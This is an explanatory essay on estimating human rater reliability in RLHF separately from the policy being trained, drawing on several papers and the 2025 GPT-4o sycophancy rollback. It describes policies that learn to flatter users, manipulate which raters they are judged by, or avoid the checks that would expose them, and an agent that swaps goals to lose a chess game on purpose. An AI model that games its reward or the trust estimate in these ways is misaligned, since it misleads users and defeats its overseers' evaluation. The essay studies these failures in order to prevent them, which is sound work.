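# Keeping the Estimation of Rater Reliability Separate from the AI Policy It Helps to Reward

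## How trust in raters determines a policy's reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its work. Developers use it where people can recognise good work but nobody can write down a rule for it, as with a helpful answer or a fitting tone. People often disagree about the same work, and some judge badly, so the training process also needs a way to decide how much each person's judgement counts. If the system being trained can influence that decision, it can get more reward by shifting weight to easily pleased judges than by doing better work. One remedy is to estimate the judges' reliability in a separate process that has a different objective and that the system cannot influence.

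### The training loop

The *policy* is the AI system being trained, viewed as a rule that maps situations to actions. A chatbot's policy maps the conversation so far to a reply. A *rater* is any person or model whose judgement of those replies serves as feedback, such as a paid annotator, a user who presses a thumbs-up button, or another AI model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions. Second, they collect raters' preferences between replies and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores a reply's quality with a single number. Third, they have the policy write many replies, score each with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. Today this is only one part of the training that follows a model's initial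 training on text. Developers also have the model imitate example answers and practise on problems whose solutions a program can verify.

Reward models usually learn from raters' comparisons of replies. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the replies' scores, and a one-point lead gives a chance of about 73%. Training finds the scores that best match raters' choices. Because the scores are fitted only to those choices, a taste that many raters share becomes part of the reward.

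When several raters have judged the same output, developers combine their judgements before fitting the reward model, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as a separate step. A majority vote gives each rater equal weight, while dropping a rater from the pool sets that rater's weight to zero. OpenAI did something close to dropping raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 model, when it "soft" rejected annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

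This process forms a loop, because the updated policy writes the next batch of replies for raters to judge. Those same judgements are often the only evidence of how good the raters are.

### A reward with trust weights

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined reward as a weighted sum:

r = Σ w_m · y_m

Here y_m is the score from rater m, and w_m is that rater's *trust weight*. The weights add up to one. The *trust estimator* is the process that sets them, which might be a manager with a spreadsheet or a statistical procedure running alongside training.

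Ghasemi and Crowley treat each score as the true value of the action plus a systematic bias plus random noise. Averaging over many raters reduces the noise but not a bias the raters share. They also prove that if the combined reward is highest for the wrong action, an algorithm that learns this reward well will choose that action almost every time, and its loss of true value will grow in proportion to the length of training.

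An example with two raters shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan and asks for an opinion, and the policy can either answer honestly or flatter the user.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Reward at equal trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Flattering answer | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

B is a *lenient rater*, one who gives high scores to outputs that do not deserve them. If B's trust weight is w, A's is 1 − w. An honest answer then earns a reward of 0.9 − 0.3w, and a flattering answer earns w. Flattery earns more once w exceeds 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69, so a policy that maximises reward will flatter above that point. Raising w from 0.6 to 0.75 therefore changes which answer earns more, even though the raters' opinions and the answers stay the same.

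The result also depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known form of the optimal policy, which multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the reply's reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With only two possible answers, training therefore multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(β(1.3w − 0.9)). If a policy starts out flattering half the time and β is 10, training cuts flattery to about 8% at equal trust but raises it to about 80% at w = 0.8.

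Real reward models give flattery higher scores on some questions. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they picked the best-scoring of N replies, agreement became more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the rest. Because they had instructed a model to agree or to correct, the 30–40% figure measures bias in the reward on constructed prompts, not how often chatbots flatter users in ordinary use.

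B could be careful and still prefer the reply that agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find that reply kinder, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

Trust weights cannot remove a bias that every rater shares. If every rater scores flattery above honesty, every weighted average will too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may acquire the same bias, in which case quality control based on their agreement will not remove it.

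OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This case involved the weighting of kinds of signal rather than individual raters, but the arithmetic is the same. The contribution of the clicks remains uncertain because OpenAI published no weights and had changed several things at once.

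Before launching a model, OpenAI tries it out on a small number of users and looks at measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The users who tried this update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched it. The same kind of approval was therefore used both in the reward and in the test of whether the reward was any good.

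### Weights that follow the reward

So far, w has been fixed in advance. A single process could instead choose both the weights and the answers, solely to maximize reward. With full trust in A, honesty gets a reward of 0.9 and flattery gets 0. With full trust in B, honesty gets 0.6 and flattery gets 1. The process would therefore choose full trust in B and flattery. No mixture of weights can do better, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term.

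Training usually takes small steps in whatever direction raises the reward, rather than comparing all the options like this. If the policy flatters with probability p, A's average score is 0.9(1 − p) and B's is 0.6 + 0.4p. If the weights follow the gradient of the reward, they shift toward the rater with the higher average, which is B once p passes 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives the general result. Its weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, and gradient ascent on Σ w_i · r_i concentrates the weight on the components with the highest expected reward. The paper is about mixtures of policies and holds each r_i fixed. The same mathematics applies to trust weights at any given moment, but the raters' averages shift as the policy learns.

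The outcome depends on how quickly the policy and the rater weights change relative to each other. When raters A and B start with equal weight and the policy flatters half the time, the policy updates favour honesty (0.75 against 0.5), while the weight updates favour B (0.8 against 0.45). If flattery falls below 23% before B's weight passes 0.69, the weights settle on A and the policy settles on honesty. If B's weight passes 0.69 first, the weights settle on B and the policy settles on flattery. A reward-following estimator can therefore end well, but whether it does depends on learning rates and starting points that have nothing to do with which rater is right.

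A rater's generosity also distorts such an estimator. While the weights are fixed, a rater who adds the same bonus to every answer doesn't affect the policy, because the bonus raises the rewards for honest and flattering answers equally. Once the weights are adjusted to increase the reward, the bonus leads the estimator to give that rater more weight.

Developers already adjust reward weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust the weights on accuracy, brevity and clarity in solutions to mathematics problems, and report mostly better trade-offs than with fixed weights. Their weights apply to objectives rather than raters. Their gradient-based method also considers how much learning each objective contributes to overall improvement, rather than which objective currently yields the most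 reward, so the drift towards B does not predict how their system would behave.

### Two requirements

The example suggests two requirements for a trust estimator. It needs a *separate objective*: the estimator must not gain from the policy's reward. And there must be *no influence*: the policy must not be able to move the estimate. (Formal definitions differ over how strictly to read "move".)

A policy can influence an estimator that has a separate objective, because the policy produces the answers on which the raters are compared. Suppose the estimator's only objective is accuracy. It samples the policy's answers, has an expert determine the correct score for each, and places all its trust in the rater whose scores are closer on average. Say the correct score is 0.7 for an honest answer and 0 for a flattering one. On honest answers, rater B is off by 0.1 and rater A by 0.2. On flattering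 answers, A is exactly right and B is off by 1. B therefore looks more accurate as long as flattering answers make up less than about 9% of the sample. A policy that answers honestly during sampling will shift all the trust to B, and can then flatter for a reward of 1. This can happen even though the estimator's objective doesn't include the reward and it measures the raters' accuracy on the sample correctly.

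This could happen in Ghasemi and Crowley's own design. In one of their tests, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with a goal, some lava and a "candy" square. The candy is worth −0.1, but 80% of the raters score it +10. The estimator occasionally checks the raters against a known safety fact and gives less weight to those who depart from it. Stepping into lava loses the agent 50 points, but the biased raters report a loss of 1. The estimator's objective is separate from the reward, but the check applies to whatever the agent has just done. If the check covers only lava, an agent that went straight for the candy would never expose the raters who overpraise it. In the experiment, the agent did run into lava, and the estimator then cut the biased majority's weight.

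Even if a policy cannot influence the rater weights, the weights may still be chosen to maximize reward. For example, a developer could fix them using an archive of old answers, half of them flattering, by choosing the weights that give the highest average reward. Rater A's scores average 0.45 on the archive and rater B's average 0.8, so B gets all the weight. A new policy trained with these weights learns to flatter, even though it did not influence them.

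### What "reliability" presupposes

Estimating a rater's reliability requires something to compare their judgements against. A statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), presents RLHF as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy and possibly varied human preferences. On this view, a rater is reliable if their judgements stay close to that function. Whether such a function exists, and whose it is, depends on what the raters are asked to do.

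Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The designers' answers are the standard, so InstructGPT's 75% threshold makes sense. Under *evidence*, annotators tell the designers something they could not settle alone, either about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about a community's views (would most people here find this offensive?). Under *authority*, annotators form a random or representative sample of the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves, so their judgements count because of who they are, not because they are correct.

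These roles call for different tests. Comparing raters' answers with ones the designers have written suits extension. Agreement among raters is informative under extension and for questions of fact, where it suggests a common standard. Coyne advises against both tests for community views and for authority, since a divided public ought to produce divided ratings.

Whether rater B should count for less depends on the question being asked. B's score of 1 for flattery is an error if the question is whether the business plan will make money, and B's weight should then be reduced. But if the question is what tone B would like to hear, the score isn't an error, and reducing B's weight would discount B's preference merely because it is the wrong one in someone else's view.

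So where raters are authorities on their own preferences, "unreliable" has to describe how a judgement was made, not its content. Someone who clicks at random, misreads the question or answers under pressure has not expressed a preference. Someone outside the population the sample is meant to represent has expressed a preference but has no standing to have it counted. A trust estimator can discount such ratings without overruling anybody. How to weight the remaining ratings is a matter of fairness. Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point and allows that group membership may justify further weighting. Both requirements still apply, arguably with more force, because a policy that could change these weights could influence whose preferences determine its reward.

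Most tasks mix the roles. Coyne advises splitting annotation by dimension and running a separate pipeline for each, with raters in the extension role for style, the evidence role for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and the authority role for political controversy. The same person could then have a high trust weight on offensiveness and a low one on dosages. Coyne concedes that this leaves open how to weigh the dimensions against each other. Doing so requires another set of weights, and a policy that can influence them could favour whichever dimension is easiest for it to score well on.

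## How rater reliability is estimated without using the policy

Whatever a trust estimator compares raters' judgements with is its *yardstick*. The policy's reward is a poor one, because it favours generous raters such as B. An estimator can instead compare raters with one another, or with *checks*, items whose right judgement the developer knows without asking the raters. (Some estimators use the reward model or the policy itself as the yardstick, which gives the policy a way to affect the result.)

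### Agreement among raters

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating each observer's error rates from patient records, even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. The method gets around the apparent circularity of comparing raters with one another, where identifying the accurate raters requires the right answers, and working out those answers requires knowing which raters are accurate.

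The model assumes that every item has a hidden true label. Each label has a prevalence, the share of items to which it applies. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely the rater is to give each answer for each true label. A perfect rater has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The model also assumes that raters err independently, so given an item's true label, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

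Estimation alternates between two steps. The first uses the current confusion matrices to calculate the probability of each label for each item. The second uses those probabilities to update each rater's confusion matrix. No round can make the observed ratings less probable under the model, and the procedure ends when the estimates barely change. It may end at a good fit that is not the best one, so the result can depend on the starting point, which is often the majority vote.

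The most probable label can differ from the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two labels, where label 1 is right for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. Two mediocre raters choose label 1 and a better rater chooses label 2. The mediocre raters choose label 1 for 75% and 65% of the items where it is right, but also for 40% and 30% of the items where it is wrong. The better rater chooses label 2 for 80% of the items where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong. Multiplying each label's frequency by the raters' rates gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or about 0.01, for label 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.077, for label 2. Dividing the second product by the sum of the two gives label 2 a probability of 89%.

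The model also handles careless raters. If a rater's answers are unrelated to the true label, they multiply the likelihood of each label by the same factor, which cancels out.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to the preferences used to train chatbots, in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. Each annotator votes for one of two replies or for a tie, so each has a 3×3 confusion matrix. Once the estimates converge, an annotator's reliability score is the mean of the matrix's three diagonal entries. An annotator who votes without reading the replies scores one third, whichever vote they favor, while one who always identifies the better reply but never votes for a tie scores two thirds.

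Huang and colleagues use the results to give each comparison its most probable label and to discard probable ties. They then weight each remaining comparison by how much the annotators agree, counting each vote in proportion to the annotator's reliability. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous comparison gets a training weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51.

This design meets both requirements from the previous section. The estimator's objective is to fit the ratings, and increasing the policy's reward does not improve that fit. The scores are final before the policy's training begins, so the policy cannot change them.

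To test the method, Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two preference datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 comparisons. They ran three standard training methods with and without reliability scores, and measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of older GPT-4 models. Using the scores raised 32 of the 36 reported win rates, with 15 of the increases statistically significant, and slightly lowered the other four. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, the scores raised Llama's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%.

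Ten of the 15 significant gains came from one training method, SimPO, which is sensitive to noisy data. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 31.6% to 12.3%. With reliability scores added, the win rate was 25.6%, still lower than with no training, so part of the benefit was in limiting the damage SimPO did.

Another part of the gain came from discarding doubtful comparisons. The estimation raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, and the method discards all ties. Huang and colleagues also tried dropping the comparisons that annotators said they were least confident about. That alone raised Llama's Arena-Hard win rate to 45.2%, about half of the full gain, but it did little on AlpacaEval 2.

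The scores themselves are harder to assess. On MultiPref they averaged 0.646, and the lowest belonged to annotators who had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one person, which may have merged several people into one. They say the scores account for the difficulty of comparisons, but the model has no term for difficulty, so someone who judged mostly hard pairs will tend to look less reliable. They also didn't compare the scores with an independent measure of accuracy. Although the higher win rates show that the training data improved, they don't show that the trusted annotators were right.

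### When most raters share a mistake

Suppose five raters each compare the same 100 pairs of replies, shown in random order. In 60 pairs, neither reply flatters the user, and all five raters pick the better one. In the other 40, one reply is honest and the other flatters. Three of the raters are lenient and always pick the flattering reply, while the other two are careful and always pick the honest one.

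| | 60 ordinary pairs | 40 pairs with flattery | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lenient raters | Better reply | Flattering reply | 100% |
| Two careful raters | Better reply | Honest reply | 60% |

If the Dawid–Skene procedure starts from majority votes, the lenient raters have won every vote, so the first recount attributes no errors to them and 40 to each careful rater. The next round of labels repeats the majority's choices, and the procedure stops.

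The wrong explanation, that the lenient raters are right, fits the ratings better, so a better starting point wouldn't help. If the careful raters are right, three people each made 40 mistakes on the same pairs, which is very unlikely under a model that assumes independent errors. If the lenient raters are right, only two people did. The second explanation makes the observed ratings about 10²⁹ times more probable, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would widen the gap. If one lenient rater became careful, the scores would swap, with the careful raters at 100% and the lenient ones at 60%.

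Sometimes the ratings alone cannot show which group of raters is right. If all 100 pairs involved flattery, the two groups would disagree every time, and "flattery is better and the careful raters are always wrong" would fit the ratings exactly as well as the reverse. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid–Skene to language models acting as judges, resolves such ties by choosing the interpretation that agrees more with the majority, and uses no items with known answers for this step. The majority therefore determines which answers are treated as correct, and the estimator scores every rater against those answers.

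Human raters often make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a set of texts in which annotators marking names tended to miss the same difficult ones. Models that act as raters may be worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that they share training data, model families and later training, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine model judges were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

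### Checking raters against known answers

Ghasemi and Crowley's method, Epistemic Source Alignment, uses checks instead of the majority. Their name for a check is an "axiom", such as a safety limit, a physical constant or a logical fact. Checks cover too little to teach the policy its task, so the method uses them only to test the raters. It works as follows:

1. Every rater starts with the same trust weight.
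2. The policy acts, and each rater m gives a score y_m.
3. With a small probability, the estimator looks up the known value z of what the policy has just done.
4. If it does so, it updates each weight by w_m ← w_m · exp(−η · |y_m − z|) and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The number η sets how heavily an error counts.
5. The policy learns from the weighted sum of the scores, whether or not a check took place.

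Raters gain nothing by scoring generously, because a score that is too high lowers their weight as much as one that is too low. If raters A and B start with equal weights and η is 0.5, one check on a flattering answer lowers B's weight from 0.5 to about 0.38.

The convergence proof depends on a condition that Ghasemi and Crowley call informational dominance. Even the least accurate truthful rater must have a smaller average error on the checks than the most accurate biased rater. If γ is the margin between them, each check multiplies the ratio of biased to truthful weight by e^(−ηγ) or less, on average. After n checks, the total weight of the biased raters is at most

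W_bias ≤ (number of biased raters ÷ number of truthful raters) · e^(−ηγn)

With 8 biased raters out of 10, the ratio starts at 4. If η is 0.5 and γ is 1, it takes 12 checks to bring the ratio below 0.01, or about 240 steps if the estimator checks 5% of the policy's steps. Increasing the majority to 98 biased raters out of 100 raises the number of checks only to 17. Reducing the margin γ to 0.1 has a much larger effect, since the original ten raters then require 120 checks, or about 2,400 steps.

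A rater who knows about the checks might try to lie as much as it can without losing weight. Ghasemi and Crowley prove a limit on this, assuming that the check equals the true reward on average and misses it by a typical amount σ. On average, a truthful rater then differs from the check by σ, while a rater whose scores are off by δ differs from it by at least δ − σ. If δ is more than 2σ, the biased rater's difference is larger, so it loses weight exponentially fast. They conclude that a rater can keep its influence only by becoming roughly honest.

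The proof assumes that truthful raters are exact, but real ones are noisy. Suppose a truthful rater's scores are as noisy as the check, with normally distributed errors. That rater will miss the check by about 1.4σ on average. A rater with no noise and a constant bias of σ will miss it by only about 1.3σ, and so will gain weight at the truthful rater's expense. Informational dominance therefore fails in this case.

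The limit also applies to a rater's average error. A rater who is accurate in 99 situations out of 100 and off by 10 in the hundredth has an average error of 0.1. The theorem does not protect against this rater once σ is 0.05 or more. Whether the error does harm depends on whether the policy can seek out the hundredth situation.

### Grid, robot and bandit tests

Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method in three simulations. In the grid world described earlier, 80% of the raters overpraised the candy and played down the lava. An agent that averaged the scores went for the candy. So did one that used the median, a standard defence against outliers, because the median rater was biased too. The agent with checks went for the goal.

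The checks worked quickly because the biased raters were off by 49 points about the lava. With η = 0.5, one such check multiplies a biased rater's weight by e^(−24.5), which reduces the ratio of biased to truthful weight from 4 to about one ten-billionth.

The second test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward as fast as it can. Eight of the ten raters penalized movement, so an agent that averaged the scores learned to stand still. An agent trained with checks reached a speed above 2 and did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The paper describes the check inconsistently. In one place it is a simple test of whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort, but in the list of settings it is the true reward itself, looked up on 10% of steps. If the second description is correct, the test shows that the method can make good use of occasional access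 to the true reward, but not that a simple, partial check is enough.

The third test was a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options and learns how good each is. Ten raters scored its choices over 5,000 rounds. Ghasemi and Crowley measured regret, the true value lost by not picking the best option, and compared their method with Dawid–Skene as the share of biased raters rose.

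| Biased raters | Dawid–Skene | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Best result | Slightly more regret |
| 20% | Best result | Works |
| 40% | Begins to pick worse options | Almost no regret |
| 60% | Collapses | Works |
| 80% | Regret grows steadily, as with plain averaging | Regret levels off |
| 100% | Fails | Fails |

Dawid–Skene collapsed above 50%, as expected from the five-rater example. An agent that imitated the majority also did badly at 80%, earning about 0.94, compared with 2.13 for the method with checks. Adding noise to the checks made the method gradually worse but did not make it fail.

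The method, as Ghasemi and Crowley describe it, rescales the raters' weights to add up to one after every check, so the weights can't all go to zero. If ten raters are biased to the same extent, each keeps a tenth of the weight, and the policy learns from their shared bias. This contradicts Ghasemi and Crowley's claim that when all the raters are biased, every weight goes to zero and the agent falls back on a random policy, which they regard as a safe default. The method would need an added rule that stops training when every rater does badly.

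### What the checks leave untested

The theorem about strategic raters assumes that the check estimates the true reward without bias. The grid check doesn't meet this assumption because it covers only the lava and has no value for the candy, the goal or an empty square.

Eight raters who are honest about lava but score the candy at +10 would be exactly as accurate on every check as the two truthful raters. The margin γ would then be zero, and the eight would keep 80% of the weight. The combined reward for the candy would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−0.1), or about 8, although its true value is −0.1. An agent without any checks would receive the same reward, and in the experiment such an agent went for the candy.

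The published test worked because Ghasemi and Crowley built the simulation so that the raters who lied about the candy also lied about the lava. Testing raters on one kind of question helps with another only if the raters who fail the first also tend to fail the second. The mathematics assumes this link without justifying it. A rater might judge dangerous instructions carefully and still favor answers that flatter their business plan.

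The path the policy takes also affects the estimate. An agent that went straight for the candy, for example, would never trigger the lava check. In the grid test, the agent began by moving entirely at random and became less random over the first 1,000 episodes, so it was almost certain to step into the lava early on, and often enough for a check to catch it. The bandit agent likewise tries every option before settling on one. A chatbot starts training with firm habits, so it might produce few of the answers that would expose a lenient rater.

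### Whether reliability belongs to the rater

A trust weight treats reliability as a property of a person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*, using two datasets of human ratings. In one, PluriHarms, people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various requests. For each person and harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers measured how much the person's ratings varied. They divided this by the variation among an equal number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A low ratio means that the person rates requests on that theme consistently.

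Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what explains differences in the ratio, using 2,216 ratios from 97 people. The harm theme explained about half of the variance (0.036) and the person about a ninth (0.008), with 0.026 left unexplained. Age, education, political views and psychological measures predicted almost nothing. They conclude that inconsistency is not a stable personal trait that a developer could predict.

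The study supports only a narrower claim, that a developer can't find the inconsistent raters by screening for background and that the topic probably matters a good deal. Dividing by each person's own variation removes some of the differences between people before they are compared. Requests within a theme also differ in how harmful they are, so a theme with a wide range of harm will give high ratios even for perfect raters. And a trait can be stable without being predictable from someone's age or politics.

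Other results from the same study don't depend on the ratio. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently. In PluriHarms, the researchers judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent, and about 17% of people's ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points.

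The instructions can have a similar effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task. A developer who had changed the wording halfway through the annotation might have blamed the annotators for the drop.

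If a rater's reliability depends on the topic, a single score can be wrong for every topic. Suppose a rater is right about tone 95% of the time and about medical dosages 55% of the time. If half the questions are on each topic, the rater's score is 75%, which gives their ratings too little weight on tone and far too much on dosages. A policy trained with this weight could earn high rewards by giving dosages that merely look right to the rater.

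The obvious remedy is a separate reliability score for each topic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does something similar for model judges, letting their error rates differ between regions of the outputs they assess. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures several aspects of a model judge separately, including its accuracy, its tendency to favour longer answers, and whether its errors coincide with those of other judges.

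Estimating a rater's accuracy from checks takes a lot of data. A rater who passes 16 of 20 checks could have a true accuracy between about 58% and 92%. Passing 80 of 100 narrows the range to 71% to 87%. PluriHarms has 36 harm themes, so even 20 checks per theme would mean 720 for every rater. Broader topics would need fewer checks, but would hide more of the differences within them.

Reliability can also change over time, as raters get tired or learn the job. Ghasemi and Crowley give this as a reason to keep updating the weights during training, but their update rule counts old checks as much as new ones. If a rater loses nearly all influence and then becomes honest, their error will match that of the other truthful raters from then on, so the ratio of their weight to the others' will not change. If a trusted rater and a distrusted one swapped behaviour after 100 checks, their weights would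 take about another 100 checks to become equal. Letting old checks count for less would shorten the delay but make the weights noisier.

Raters' consistency can be measured without knowing the right answers, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Weighting by consistency would therefore have made the standard of harm stricter. That would not necessarily be an improvement, because a person can be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weighting leads to better reward models.

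### Hidden test questions in annotation work

Companies that pay people for annotations face a simpler version of the same problem, because some workers click through without reading. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write that the industry relies on an honour code or on laborious checks by experts. They propose "golden questions", a check that surveys have long used. The company mixes questions with known answers into the ordinary work and pays a bonus to annotators who do well on them.

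In one version of their model, an annotator pays attention with probability θ and otherwise guesses. On an obvious question with two options, this annotator is right with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2, so someone who pays attention half the time gets 75% right. If the company asks 20 golden questions and requires at least 18 right answers for a bonus, that annotator still earns it about 9% of the time.

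Adding questions helps less than it would in an ordinary statistical test, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. In an ordinary test, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially as the number of questions n increases. Liu and colleagues prove that when annotators choose how hard to work in response to the bonus, the rate of improvement is much slower, proportional to 1/√(n log n). Going from 20 questions to 80 reduces this quantity by a little under 60%.

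They derive two rules for choosing golden questions. The answer should be highly certain, so that a wrong response is good evidence of carelessness. The question should also look like ordinary work, so that annotators can't save their attention for the tests. In experiments on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, golden questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey trick of telling people which option to select.

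Suitable questions are hard to find for chatbot replies. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preferences typically have no true label, because people may have good reasons to prefer different replies. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to help choose questions, but if that model learned from lenient raters, its most confident judgements may include some of their mistakes.

Another option is to show annotators some items they have already rated. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the work, with at least 20 other items in between so that annotators don't simply remember their answers. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This method doesn't require right answers, so it can be used even for questions of taste.

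Both methods detect carelessness much better than leniency. In the five-rater example, the 60 ordinary pairs would make good golden questions, because the better reply is obvious to everyone. The lenient raters would get all of them right and earn the bonus. They would also pass a test with repeated items, since they prefer flattery every time.

A check can catch a lenient rater only if it offers a choice between an honest reply and a flattering one, and the developer knows which is right. Prompts in which the user states a false belief, like those of Shapira and colleagues, are a natural source of such checks. They are less certain in Liu and colleagues' sense, because some attentive raters will share the user's belief and choose the wrong reply. That makes them bad test questions for identifying careless workers, but the estimator needs to find those raters' errors if the aim is to set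 trust weights for a policy that could earn reward by agreeing with users.

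## What it means for a policy to have no influence on a trust estimate

If the policy can steer raters towards easier work, a developer may learn nothing from prompts that would expose a lenient rater. Requiring that the policy have no influence on the trust estimate should rule this out, but "no influence" has two standard definitions. The weaker one requires that the policy cannot change the estimate on average, while the stronger one requires that the estimate depend only on facts that the policy's actions cannot change.

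### Learning a reward while pursuing it

Both definitions come from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), which studies an agent that learns what its reward is while trying to earn it. In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer determines which reward function the child adopts. The banking reward is easier to earn, worth 10 compared with 1 for medicine.

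The agent's actions and observations form a history h. A learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h) once the history is complete. The agent doesn't know which environment μ it is in, but it starts with a prior probability for each. The process is *uninfluenceable* if a fixed rule P(R | μ) links environments to reward functions, so that the agent only ever learns which environment it is in:

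P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

This holds if the parents agree with each other and the child merely doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was already settled.

The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, meaning the average of the candidates weighted by their final probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging P(μ | h) over the histories that any policy might produce gives back the prior P(μ). The formula above therefore averages to Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ), which doesn't depend on the policy.

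A process can be unriggable and still be open to influence. Suppose each parent answers "banker" or "doctor" by an independent coin flip. The child expects either career with equal probability whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child's choice of parent decides the career, rather than any prior fact.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap this for a reward if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, the goal is a white victory with probability one half. The agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

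Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments always suffices. However, the matching process can be artificial. For a child whose parents would both say banker, it gives 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. In a trust estimate, this would mean a weight of 1.5 on one rater and −0.5 on another. Because the expected reward functions match, the best behaviour is also the same, so the substitute for the chess process still leads the agent to lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability therefore protects a trust estimate only if the facts that determine the estimate are the ones the developer cares about, such as how accurate a rater is.

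A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a certain loss. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 for either career. Asking the mother yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father would have earned 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the best policy to make one.

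In their gridworld version, an agent whose parents would both say "doctor" avoids asking either of them. It stays undecided between the two rewards and collects the banker's money, which earns 4.9 when the agent weights the two rewards equally but −0.1 under the correct reward. A policy that avoids the prompts on which a lenient rater would fail is in a similar position.

### Checks that the policy can choose

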